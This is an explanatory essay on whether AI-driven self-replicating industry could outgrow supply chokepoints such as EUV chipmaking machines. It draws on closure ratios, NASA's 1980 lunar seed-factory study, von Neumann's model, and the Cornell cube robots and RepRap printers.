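# Self-replicating automated industry and whether supply controls can last

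## What are supply chokepoints, and why might machines that copy themselves dissolve them?

A supply chokepoint is a scarce input or production step with so few suppliers that withholding it stops everyone downstream. Governments have long used chokepoints to hold back technologies they consider dangerous or strategically valuable. A state that can get neither enriched uranium nor plutonium cannot build a nuclear weapon, however good its physicists are, and a state that cannot get the right manufacturing equipment cannot make the fastest computer chips. Supply-side controls like these deny people the materials or equipment they need, rather than persuading or punishing them.

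Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could automate factories, mines and power plants so fully that together they could build more of themselves. Such an industry might eventually produce whatever its opponents withheld, so supply controls might not last.

### The machine that prints the best chips

The best-known chokepoint of the 2020s is the machine that prints the finest circuits onto silicon discs using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation of machines. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines. According to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?*, ASML has spent three decades and billions of dollars on the technology, and each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars and is roughly the size of a bus. TSMC, a Taiwanese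 firm downstream of ASML, manufactures advanced chips for designers such as Nvidia. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter on the chip industry, calls both firms chokepoints. US-led export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so a Chinese chipmaker may have the money, engineers and customers but no one to sell it the machines.

People who want a restraint to last tend to look for an object like the EUV machine. There are few enough of these machines to count, their price keeps the number of buyers small, and a buyer who loses one will notice. Because a single firm makes them, controlling them requires the cooperation of one company and its government, while a ban on using advanced chips would need inspectors in every data centre. Chip designs and the files of numbers that make up trained AI models are much harder to control, because anyone who has one can copy it quickly and at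 almost no cost, and nobody can tell afterwards how many copies exist.

Counting works less well for parts than for whole machines. Silicon Canals reported that US officials first claimed an EUV machine had reached China, then narrowed the claim to specialised transport equipment and components. According to the outlet, ASML's telemetry (data the company collects remotely from its installed machines) should reveal a missing machine but might not reveal a component that passed through a third-party supplier. The outlet also described the MATCH Act, a bill US lawmakers introduced in April 2026. It would extend the ban on exports to China to ASML's older machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt the same rules before Washington acted alone.

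A chokepoint gives power to whoever controls it, whatever their motives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, therefore recommends spreading the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one party can use them to gain extreme power.

### A restraint that would have to last

How long a control must last depends on its purpose. An export control on chips may succeed if it preserves a lead of a few years. A control would have to last far longer to support the long reflection, a period proposed by MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord in which humanity, having made itself safe, puts off irreversible choices while it thinks about its values.

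In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. He wants humanity to reduce that risk first, then work out what the best future would be, and only then build it. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that the middle phase "could be as long as it needs to be". MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion "a million years or something", in interviews collected by a forum user, MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He argues that people of the past, such as Aristotle in his views on slavery, were very confident in abominable moral views,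 that we probably are too, and that a civilisation which may last billions of years loses almost nothing by waiting before it commits itself. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes the goal as a "stable state of the world in which we are safe from calamity" and can debate what a good society would be.

The proposal calls for at least two kinds of restraint. Nobody may settle other star systems in the meantime, and no culture may become strong enough to conquer the rest. To prevent such conquest, MacAskill has floated the idea of international limits on the population of any one country. How to enforce these restraints is largely unresolved. MacAskill said in one of those interviews that the set-up still needed a great deal of work, and Ord expects fights over it. One obvious way to enforce them would be to deny equipment to would-be defectors, because that does not depend on their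 consent.

How reliable a control must be depends on how long it has to last. If a control has the same chance of failing every year, it has even odds of lasting ten years when that chance is about 7 per cent. For even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the chance must be about 0.007 per cent, or one in 14,000. Over that long a period, a smuggling ring or rival programme could defeat the control even if it were very unlikely to do so in any given year.

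Some people doubt that the pause is worth having. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a society cut off from growth and competition would get worse at reasoning, including moral reasoning, and that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and expansion into space. The essay criticizes the harsh version of the pause that later generations might adopt, and concedes that MacAskill does not clearly forbid growth. Anyone persuaded by this argument would worry less about a control that lapsed after a few decades.

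### Industry that builds more industry

A self-replicating industry is a set of factories, mines, power plants and robots that together can build another such set. No single machine has to copy itself. For example, a lathe cuts shafts for excavators, the excavators dig ore, a furnace turns the ore into steel, and other machines turn the steel into lathes. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, says individual robots "probably won't be able to replicate themselves", but an array of machines in many factories might do so collectively.

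In one sense the world economy already copies itself, since it makes all its own lathes, furnaces and power stations. But every step requires human workers, which it cannot manufacture. Binder (2026) bases his argument on this limit in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Extra factories are of little use to a country with nobody to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder argues that if an AI could do all the cognitive work that humans do, it could also operate robots, which factories can make. The economy could then produce every input it needs, including workers, and reinvest its output in more capacity. He grants that current AI systems are not close to this.

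The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who took it up after working on the first electronic computers in the 1940s. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a memory tape, the machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, throws it back if it is not, and joins the right parts in order. When the copy's body is complete, the machine copies its own tape into it and switches it on. Sceptics had objected that a machine can build only things simpler than itself, or that a machine containing a description of itself would also have to contain a description of that description, and so on for ever. The tape avoids this regress because the machine uses it first as instructions to follow and then as a pattern to duplicate. Von Neumann later worked out a mathematically rigorous version on a grid of cells,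 each with 29 possible states.

He left aside the question of where the parts come from. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) pointed out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* that the sea supplies his machine with fairly advanced components ready-made. Copying becomes trivial if the components are advanced enough. A robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would count as reproducing itself. Their volume records a summer study that NASA, the US space agency, held in 1980 at the University of Santa Clara. One team there studied what it called the problem of closure, which is whether a system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it uses. The team sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, use local resources and grow into a plant able to replicate itself and make other products, including transportable seed factories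 for other worlds. The plan was attractive because the industrial base could keep growing without drawing on the Earth's energy and ores, or on human workers, who are expensive to keep on the Moon and at risk there.

Interest in the idea revived among people who study advanced AI. In May 2025 Forethought gave it its current name, the industrial explosion, and described three stages. AI systems first direct human workers and make them more productive, robots then replace the workers, and eventually the machinery shrinks towards the atomic scale. Forethought guesses that the robot population would at first double in about a year. Binder estimates a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy, using production data and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says explosive industrial growth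 is likely to follow AI-driven research, and warns that such rapid change would by default leave no time for "extended deliberation", which one co-author hopes will last 10,000 years.

### The argument that every supply control is temporary

If industry can copy itself, a country or group that lacks some input need not depend on the seller for ever. It can try to grow until it is able to make the input. The argument has four premises:

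1. A machine system can come to make everything it needs.
2. It grows fast compared with the time a control must hold.
3. No specialised input lies permanently beyond it.
4. Someone who wants to escape the control can obtain a seed and run it where the controllers cannot stop it.

Conclusion: every supply-side control is temporary.

A seed is the smallest set of equipment from which a self-replicating industry can grow, and a specialised input is a part, material or machine that only a few producers can make, such as a leading-edge chip. A government that cannot buy ASML's EUV chipmaking machines, for example, could acquire a seed of robots, machine tools and the AI to run them, and set them to building more of the same. At first the growing industry would run on stockpiled chips and whatever older types it could make. After enough doublings it would have the labour and equipment to build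 the mirrors, the light source and the rest of an EUV machine, and the refusal to sell would no longer block it.

The first and third premises look alike, but premise 1 concerns what the industry needs to keep copying itself, while premise 3 concerns the particular thing under control. If premise 1 is false, controllers can halt the growth by withholding whatever the industry still has to import. As for premise 3, an industry might copy itself with simple chips that many countries can make and never master leading-edge ones, in which case a control on leading-edge chips would still work. Binder defends something close to premise 1 when he writes that the automated sector would need no human labour and no inputs from the rest of the economy, and that the Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's.

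What counts as "fast" in premise 2 depends on how long the control has to last, and slower growth is enough to threaten a longer control. An industry that doubles every year is a serious threat to an export control meant to hold for five years, but one that doubles every twenty years is not. Over a long reflection of 10,000 years, even an industry that doubled only once a century would double a hundred times, growing by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far more than the Earth has matter for.

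Premise 4 requires both a seed and a place to run it. Binder argues that competition would defeat attempts to regulate the robots away. If one US state forbids them, the build-out moves to a neighboring state. If the United States abstains and China does not, China soon has the larger industrial base. Even if both abstained, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Because the temptation to use them would persist, he concludes that "someone would say yes." The other possible location is the Moon and the asteroids, where the 1980 team hoped to put its factories.

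The conclusion that supply controls are temporary leaves open how long they last, and a control that lasts five hundred years is worth far more than one that lasts five. The conclusion also applies only to denying people supplies. Treaties backed by inspection, threats of punishment and lack of interest also restrain people, and others might still persuade or deter the owner of an industry that could make anything.

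Premises 1 and 3 are engineering claims whose truth depends on ores, process chemistry, precision and know-how, not on what governments want. Premise 2 combines an engineering quantity, the doubling time, with a political or moral one, how long people want the restraint to last. Premise 4 is mostly political because it depends on who would sell or leak a seed, who would inspect, and how much force a state would use to stop a rival's factories from growing. It also depends on the size of the seed, which is an engineering matter, because controllers have a better chance of intercepting equipment that fills a port than equipment that fits in one ship.

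## What is a closure ratio, and what does it say about control?

A closure ratio is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-replicating system can make. If a group of factories makes 96 per cent of what goes into a copy of itself and buys the other 4 per cent, its closure ratio is 96 per cent. The purchases give outsiders some control over the factories, since a seller can refuse to sell. But one system can be much harder to restrain than another with the same ratio.

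### The parts von Neumann supplied free

Von Neumann's machine copies itself using parts it picks out of a "sea", and it makes none of those parts. Measured by the share of its parts that it makes, its closure ratio is zero, yet it can go on copying itself until the sea runs out of parts.

Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, listed seven kinds of part in von Neumann's model, all floating on an infinite lake. Switches and delays do the computing, a muscle-like element moves things, a sensor recognises parts, and the rest are cutters, welders and girders. The instruction tape is a zigzag of girders, with an extra girder at a joint for a one and none for a zero. Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished manuscript, thought the model suited to studying control and logic but not physics or chemistry, because its parts are far larger than atoms and molecules. The model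 also ignores energy, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Von Neumann left energy for later, thinking he might add a battery.

In lectures in 1949, von Neumann conceded that taking the parts for granted left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half, but he thought anyone who started from single atoms would get stuck on the physics.

Von Neumann's self-replicating machine collects ready-made parts from a lake, so whoever owned the lake could stop the machine by fencing it off. In real industry, the parts have to be made. Rolling girders takes a mill, and someone also has to make the mill's rollers, bearings and motor.

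### Closing the loop in parts, materials, energy and information

In the 1980 NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath record several kinds of closure, and a system needs all of them to copy itself unaided.

- **Parts closure** means that the system can make every one of its components. To test for it, imagine taking the whole factory to pieces and asking whether the factory could have made each piece.
- **Materials closure** means that it can get every element, alloy and process chemical from its surroundings.
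- **Energy closure** means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to run the copying.
- **Information closure** means that it can direct every step itself.

A lunar plant that people control by radio from Earth lacks information closure, so cutting the radio link would stop it as surely as withholding a part.

The usual evidence that full closure is possible is that existing industry already makes its own machines. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, another writer on self-replication, who argued this from the factories of the United States alone. The argument works better for the whole world, since American chipmakers buy their EUV machines from the Netherlands. Even then, it shows only that a very large economy can make all its own machines. The 1980 team said that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

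The team did give a condition for the size to be finite. A designer starts with a list of parts, adds whatever is needed to make them, then adds whatever is needed to make the additions, and so on. The list grows for ever if each part requires more than one new part on average, and converges to a finite size if each requires fewer than one. With 1,000 kinds of part at the start and half a new kind for each, the total is 1,000 / (1 − 0.5), or 2,000 kinds. With 0.9 of a new kind for each, it is 10,000. Small changes in how much machinery a part requires can therefore greatly change the size of the smallest closed system.

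A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of part it needs. The team also asked for quantitative closure, which means making enough of each part, and throughput closure, which means making them fast enough. If a copy of the factory contained 2,000 electric motors and the factory's one winding machine made two a day, the copy would take 1,000 days even if everything else were ready in a month. This shortage would slow growth, but the factory could fix it by building more winding machines. It depends on a seller only for the kinds of parts it can't make.

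Materials closure depends on the ground under the factory. The team measured it with an extraction ratio, the tonnes of soil that a plant must process to get enough of one element for a tonne of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. The soil in the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 per cent iron and contains 14.4 parts per million of copper. Machinery that is 60 per cent iron therefore needs about 5 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery to supply its iron. If it is also 1 per cent copper, it needs about 750 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery to supply the copper.

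The element that requires the most soil sets the total, because a plant that has dug enough soil for its copper has more than enough iron. Of the three mixtures the team tested, one with 18 elements reached full closure at 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of product, while those with 28 and 84 elements, based on American consumption, needed 1,631 and 2,984 tonnes. All three passed 90 per cent closure between 2 and 14 tonnes. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper.

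Designers can also avoid imports by building something simpler. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery argues that the only way to reach closure is to cut the variety of materials, parts and manufacturing processes. He judges a modern chip foundry, which uses about 30 complex physical and chemical processes, totally infeasible inside a self-replicating system. He therefore gives up present-day computers and high-efficiency solar cells and considers vacuum tubes and electromagnetic relays instead. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also argues that closure favours "simplicity over sophistication", and that lunar and asteroid material together would allow full physical closure. Nobody has built such a system, so this is a claim about a design. Even if it is right, the system would be little threat to a control on advanced chips, because it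 reaches closure by doing without them.

### One factory, several ratios

Engineers call the items that a system must import "vitamins". Freitas and Merkle trace the analogy to vitamin C, which people must get from food even though they can reproduce. Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable, with microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments among the likely imports. These studies looked at factories making particular products, not copies of themselves, so the range is a weak guide to what a self-replicating system could achieve.

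A closure figure also depends on what it counts. Imagine a 100-tonne set of machinery that makes everything it needs except its electronics. With invented but not absurd numbers, its closure might look like this:

| Measure | Whole set | Imported | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 100 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes | 99.9% |
| Number of parts | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 98% |
| Kinds of part | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
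| Value | $50 million | $20 million | 60% |

All four figures describe the same factory with the same import list. Mass became the standard measure because most of this work concerned space, where freight makes up most of the cost. Ellery assumed that delivery to the Moon would cost $2 million per kilogram, so 4 tonnes of vitamins would cost $8 billion. Friedman observed that 96 per cent closure cuts the shipped mass 25-fold, which matters a great deal at that price but much less on Earth, where a lorry can deliver 4 tonnes.

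Closure measured by counting parts depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Merkle point out that a modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 unique parts, while a tiny device assembled from single atoms of every natural element would have only 92 kinds. Closure measured by value has a different flaw, because it depends on prices. If an embargo makes imported chips ten times as expensive, the factory's closure by value falls even though nothing inside the factory has changed.

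Every measure also needs a line between a part and a raw material. In *RepRap*, a paper on a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) ask whether the raw material is an etched circuit board, the uniform copper-clad board it was made from, or only the copper, glass and epoxy resin. They answer as a court might, by asking what a reasonable person would say. That is sensible for describing a printer, but a factory that buys sheet steel could report nearly full closure or very little, depending on whether its owners counted the steel as a raw material or a part. A controller should therefore ask for the factory's import list, not just its closure ratio.

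### What the imports add up to

If a seed has mass m and a closure ratio c by mass, each copy needs (1 − c) × m of vitamins. After n doublings there are 2<sup>n</sup> sets of machinery, of which all but the original are copies, so the total import is

(1 − c) × m × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)

At 96 per cent closure, each copy of a 100-tonne seed needs 4 tonnes of vitamins. Ten doublings add 1,023 copies, which need 4,092 tonnes. At 99.9 per cent closure, each copy needs 100 kilograms and the total is about 102 tonnes, roughly the load of one large cargo aircraft. In both cases the industry grows from 100 tonnes to 102,400.

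Some designs depend on imports deliberately. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a plant, run by astronauts or remote operators, that makes almost all the parts for its growth from local resources but gets most of its complicated machinery from Earth. Such a plant would grow exponentially only while the shipments did too.

A self-replicating plant needs more imports than the vitamins for new copies. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) also counts recurring imports, such as high-purity reagents, electrodes and process gases, and notes that these are still needed as industrial closure rises. In its model, if a plant's recurring imports weigh too much compared with the products they help to make, enlarging the plant never makes up for the imported mass. A ratio that counts only the finished machine leaves out these recurring imports. The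 1980 team mentioned a better measure, the Tukey ratio, which divides external supplies per unit of time by all the inputs needed for replication. It is zero for a fully closed system.

### Growth under an embargo

If the sellers stop selling, a system below full closure can build only as many copies as its stock of vitamins allows. With 40 tonnes in store and 4 tonnes needed per copy, it can build ten copies. The table shows the same calculation for other closure ratios, again for a 100-tonne seed.

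| Closure by mass | Vitamins per copy | Imports for ten doublings | Copies from a 40-tonne stock | Doublings before growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 4 | 2.3 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 40 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 102 tonnes | 400 | 8.6 |
| 99.99% | 10 kg | 10 tonnes | 4,000 | 12.0 |

Cutting the imported share to a tenth of its current level, or stockpiling ten times as many imported parts, allows ten times as many copies, but that is only about 3.3 extra doublings. If an early robot economy doubles every year, as Forethought guesses, a tenfold larger stockpile delays the end of growth by a little over three years. That is a minor setback for a controller who has to hold out for a century, but it would defeat an export control meant to preserve a five-year lead, since the rival could do all the growing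 it needed from its stockpile.

When the 40 tonnes run out, the owner can't build more sets, but the eleven that exist can go on making steel, tools or weapons until they wear out. Suppose, however, that each set also uses half a tonne of imported reagents and electrodes a year, which must come from the same 40 tonnes. An owner who builds seven copies uses 28 tonnes and then has eight sets running, which use up the remaining 12 tonnes in three years. An owner who built no copies could keep the original set running for 80 years. Growing under an embargo therefore brings the shutdown closer, so a controller who can withhold consumables has much more control than one who can withhold only parts.

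The owner's best response is to use the time to produce more of the imports locally. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* describes such a strategy for the Moon.

 The paper, published in 2016, would land a small and primitive set of machines and let each generation build something more advanced than itself, until the industry needs nothing from Earth. Suppose the first copy needs 4 tonnes of vitamins and the need per copy shrinks to a fraction r of its previous value with every doubling. The total need is then

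4 × (1 + 2r + (2r)<sup>2</sup> + …) tonnes

because each doubling builds twice as many copies as the one before. If r is 0.4, the sum never exceeds 20 tonnes, and an owner with 40 tonnes in store can grow without limit. If r is 0.5, every doubling takes 4 tonnes and the stock lasts for ten. If r is 0.7, it runs out before the fifth. An embargo therefore fails if the owner can more than halve the need for imports each time the industry doubles.

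The decline is unlikely to be this smooth. The same paper calls nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure, because making chips takes heavy, high-tech equipment that would absorb much of the industry's effort during replication. If the chips needed per copy fall quickly at first and then stay at 10 kilograms, ten doublings take about 10 tonnes of chips and twenty take about 10,500 tonnes. A stockpile could therefore support many doublings, but it would eventually run out.

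### The items that decide the matter

A vitamin, meaning an input that a self-replicating system needs but cannot make, can stop growth however little it weighs. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria genetically engineered so that they cannot make thymidine, a chemical they need. Outside the gut, where there is none to absorb, the bacteria die within 72 hours, even though they can make nearly everything else. In the same way, a control on chips could be fully effective against an industry with 99.9 per cent closure, if chips are the missing 0.1 per cent and nobody will sell or smuggle them.

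These parts are also easy to stockpile because they are light. Jensen's *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a design that relies on such a stockpile. A single rocket carries four robots and several thousand circuit-board modules made on Earth to an asteroid, where the robots use local material to build the bodies of more robots and all their simpler tools. In his simulation, they number about 3,000 after twelve years, more than nine doublings, without another delivery. The stock of modules limits how many robots there can be, but a limit in the thousands may be high enough for the owner's purpose, and then an embargo imposed after the launch would achieve nothing.

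Total tonnage can mislead too. Suppose each copy needs 3.9 tonnes of bearings and instruments and 100 kilograms of chips, and the warehouse holds 39.6 tonnes of bearings and instruments and 0.4 tonnes of chips. The owner can build only four copies before the chips run out, although the 40-tonne stock weighs as much as the parts for ten. Dividing the stock of each item by the amount one copy needs gives the number of copies that item can supply, and the smallest of these numbers is how many the owner can build.

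Who sells the item also matters. Jones and colleagues observe that almost every living species depends on others to survive and breed, apart from a few microbes that live in mineral surroundings. Species have spread despite this dependence because the things they need remain available. Similarly, an industry that imports a tenth of its mass from many willing sellers can grow about as freely as one that imports nothing. If firms in dozens of countries will supply the ball bearings it needs, a controller has to persuade every one of those governments to block sales, whereas one or two refusals may be enough to cut off leading-edge chips.

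Tools need separate treatment because a factory does not use them up with each copy it makes. A shipment of chips is enough for a fixed number of copies, whereas a machine that makes chips can supply new copies until it wears out. Friedman noted that many tons of such equipment produce only a few ounces of chips, which is why microelectronics top everyone's list of vitamins. It also means that the equipment is far harder to hide or hoard than the chips, and that a controller who lets one chip plant through gives up much more than by letting through the same weight of chips.

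The useful measure for control is a short table that lists, for each import, how many sellers would have to refuse, how many copies the owner could build from stock, and how long the existing factories could run without fresh supplies. An industry at 90 per cent closure by mass may be beyond control if its imports are ordinary and plentiful, while one at 99.9 per cent may be easy to halt if it needs a chip that only one country sells and its owner has stored enough for only three copies. The size of the stock is the hardest to estimate, because a rival has good reason to hide it and a few tonnes of chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

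## How close have designs and working machines come to copying themselves?

Both a robot that assembles copies of itself from ready-made modules and a factory that mines its own ore can be called self-replicating. A supplier could stop the robot from copying itself by withholding the modules, but would have far less to withhold from the factory. *Feasibility*, a chapter of the 1980 NASA team's report, proposes a scale of four increasingly demanding demonstrations for telling such machines apart.

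- Phase A: a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the duplicate and turns it on. The duplicate must then do the same, which the team called the fertility test.
- Phase B: the robot also assembles useful products from supplied parts.
- Phase C: people supply only industrial stock such as ingots, bars and sheet metal, and the robot has to make every part.
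- Phase D: people supply only ores, minerals and soil.

The team expected phase C to be much harder than A and B, because the robot would also have to make the machines that shape its parts, and expected phase D to be the hardest. Outsiders would also have less to withhold in phases C and D. The supplies for phases A and B include every motor and circuit board, while phase C needs only basic stock, much of which many countries sell.

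### A factory for the Moon, on paper

The team's own two designs aimed directly for phase D. The first, based on work by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, was a field of identical factories on the Moon. Each would build three copies and then turn to other products, so one factory would become 40 after three generations. The team thought this design might need gigawatts of electricity. The second, called the Lunar Manufacturing Facility, would start from a 100-ton seed that needed about 1.7 megawatts. The power needs of these two designs from the same summer study differed several hundredfold, which suggests that little was known about the smallest size at which such a factory would work.

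The 100-ton seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would first melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, essentially front loaders, would then dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry the soil to chemical plants, which would use hydrofluoric acid to separate out metals and other elements. A fabrication section would turn these into parts, and robots in an assembly section would fit the parts together and install new machinery at the edge of the disc. A roof of solar cells would power everything, and a computer at the hub would direct it. The team estimated the mass of each piece:

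| Part of the seed | Estimated mass |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 tonne |
| Paving robots | 12 tonnes |
| Mining robots | 4.4 tonnes |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 tonnes |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 tonnes |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6–7 tonnes |
| Central computer | 2.2 tonnes |
| Solar canopy | 22 tonnes |
| Whole seed | 63–146 tonnes |

The range for the total includes 100 tons, but the team chose that number rather than deriving it from the design work. They chose it partly because NASA could plausibly deliver it, since it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could land, and partly because it fell between earlier guesses. The replication time of one year was also an assumption, which the team called a "strawman". The estimates support a weaker claim, that machinery weighing roughly 100 tons could process enough material in a year of work to make another 100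 tons. In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. The factory therefore doubles every two calendar years.

The number of parts also rests on an assumption. The team had no parts list, so in *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, it assumed that the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which gives a million parts in a 100-ton seed. The average part weighs about 0.5 kilograms in a car and about 1 kilogram in a large aircraft, which would give the seed only 200,000 or 100,000 parts. The team deliberately chose the lighter part because more parts mean more work for the factory. It also guessed that the million parts would come in about a thousand kinds. To make a million parts in a year, the robot that makes the casting moulds would have to shape one about every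 30 seconds without a break.

To make these parts the team settled on four processes out of the roughly 300 in widespread industrial use:

- Plaster casting makes most of the shaped parts, chiefly in aluminium.
- Vapour deposition, which condenses metal vapour on a surface, makes thin sheet for mirrors, solar cells and wire.
- Extrusion draws molten basalt into fibre for insulation.
- Laser machining cuts, welds and finishes the tenth or so of parts that need it.

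The team considered whether each process could reproduce its own tools. It chose a carbon dioxide laser because the Moon has usable traces of the gases it needs, while the yttrium or neodymium for a crystal laser would be very scarce there. A laser also needs accurate mirrors, and an adviser pointed out that an existing laser is precise enough to finish a rough mirror for the next one.

None of this proves that the factory could make all its own parts. The team estimated that checking every part, down to the screws and washers, would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and said a rigorous demonstration was beyond the scope of its study. It argued instead that complicated machines on Earth consist largely of the same few classes of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and gaskets, so if the four processes can make every class, the factory can probably make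 itself.

The argument is reasonable for a gearbox but much weaker for electronics, because the list of two dozen part classes contains nothing more electronic than wire and cable. The team assigned microchip production to a separate plant, whose mass it put at 7,000 kilograms in the appendix and 3,000 kilograms in the table of the seed's components. The low end of the fabrication estimate, 137 kilograms, is too small to include a plant of either mass. The 7,000-kilogram figure came from a personal communication, not a design. The chip plant is the hardest component of the best-known design for a self-copying factory, and it has had the least engineering work. A small chip plant seemed less far-fetched in 1980 than it does now, because chips were far simpler. Ellery rules out a modern chip foundry in any self-replicating system.

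The team worried about how much memory a full description of the seed would take. It estimated about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Writing instructions that could run a mine, a chemical works and a machine shop for years without people is a harder problem. The team thought the automation for fabrication and assembly could be ready within 10 to 20 years, given dedicated money and staff.

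### Robots that assemble robots

The Replicating Systems Concepts Team's *Realization*, another chapter of the same report, describes a much simpler first step, called phase A. Robot 1 fetches printed circuit cards and limb sections from a depot and assembles Robot 2. It plugs in Robot 2's power cord, copies its own software onto a diskette, inserts the diskette into Robot 2's computer and presses the start button. Robot 2 then builds Robot 3. The team wanted the parts bolted together, not glued or welded, so that the robots could take one another apart and repeat the demonstration. It estimated that this would take five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars, and warned that engineers would have to redesign robot arms before similar arms could assemble them.

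In later stages, the depot would supply smaller pieces. The robots would learn to build the circuit cards and limbs from chips, motors, bearings and gears, and finally to build the machines that make gears and circuit boards. The size of the supplied pieces is therefore a fair measure of how far a phase A machine has progressed.

By that measure, the best-known laboratory replicator is at the very beginning. Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), with Hod Lipson at Cornell University, reported it in *Self-reproducing machines*. Each robot is a stack of cubes about 10 centimetres wide. According to the university's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), every cube contains the same machinery and a complete copy of the program, can swivel along a diagonal, and has electromagnets on its faces that grip or release other cubes. A four-cube robot bends over and sets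 one of its own cubes on the table. The remaining three pick up more cubes from feeding stations and add them to the new robot, which has to help by standing itself up because a robot cannot reach over another of the same height. The process takes about two and a half minutes, with no human help except to refill the feeding stations, according to the paper's figure caption, which the blogger pmokeefe (2005) reproduced in *Robotics*.

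People supplied the cubes with motors, magnets and software already inside, so the robot did not have to copy its program into the new one. Both robots drew power through contacts in the table. The robot only arranged identical cubes in the right order, and the Cornell group acknowledged that it had no other useful function. Like von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts, it has a closure ratio of zero.

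Lipson answers the objection that the machine does not self-replicate by saying that self-replication is a continuum and depends on surroundings. His group noted that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. This is a sound point about definitions, but what matters for a supply control is who provides the surroundings, and in this case a graduate student supplied the cubes.

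The Cornell announcement listed only two earlier physical devices that could replicate: one moved along tracks and assembled Lego parts, and the other was a set of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when pushed. *More Recent Developments*, a book chapter surveying the subject, cites a 2020 review by Moses and Chirikjian for the physical machines that followed, up to 2019. Some of these built copies from pieces smaller than a complete module. A robot described in 2007 copied itself by assembling seven subsystems, and in 2010 Lee and Chirikjian reported one that copied itself from simple components. All of these machines still count as phase A because none made its own components.

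### A printer that prints most of a printer

By contrast, the RepRap, a 3D printer developed from 2005 at the University of Bath under Adrian Bowyer, can make parts but cannot assemble them. It lays down thin layers of molten plastic that harden into solid objects, including some components of another RepRap. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reported that when a prototype first produced most of its own printed parts, Vik Olliver, a team member in Auckland, assembled them.

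The printer therefore does not fit neatly on NASA's scale. It works from raw stock, as phase C requires, and like a phase B machine it makes useful goods, such as door handles, sandals and coat hooks. But it fails phase A because a person has to build the copy.

According to RepRap's website, the printer could make 70 per cent of itself, and later versions would print their own circuitry but not their chips. A later variant called the Snappy can make 73 per cent of itself by volume, partly because printed racks and pinions replace belts and bearings. The share would be lower by mass, because the steel and copper that the printer cannot make are several times denser than plastic, and probably lower still by value. Ellery lists threaded metal rods, fasteners, electric motors, the controller and other electronics, and sensors as parts that have to come from outside. He notes that the plastic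 parts are the simplest ones in the machine.

Bowyer had hoped that the printers would multiply exponentially. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) recounts a lecture in which he compared the printer with a moulding machine that makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour. If each RepRap made one comb and one copy of itself a day, a single printer would become 262,144 after 18 days. Together they would make 262,144 combs a day, compared with 240,000 from the moulding machine running day and night.

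RepRap printers spread quickly at first. Jones and colleagues estimated in their 2011 paper that about 4,500 had been built in two and a half years. If they had all descended from one printer by steady doubling, the population would have doubled about every two and a half months. That pace depended on thousands of people willing to assemble printers and on shops willing to sell them motors and chips, and a shortage of either would have ended it. Five years later, Hackaday wrote that the number of RepRaps might never grow exponentially, although the number and quality of designs could.

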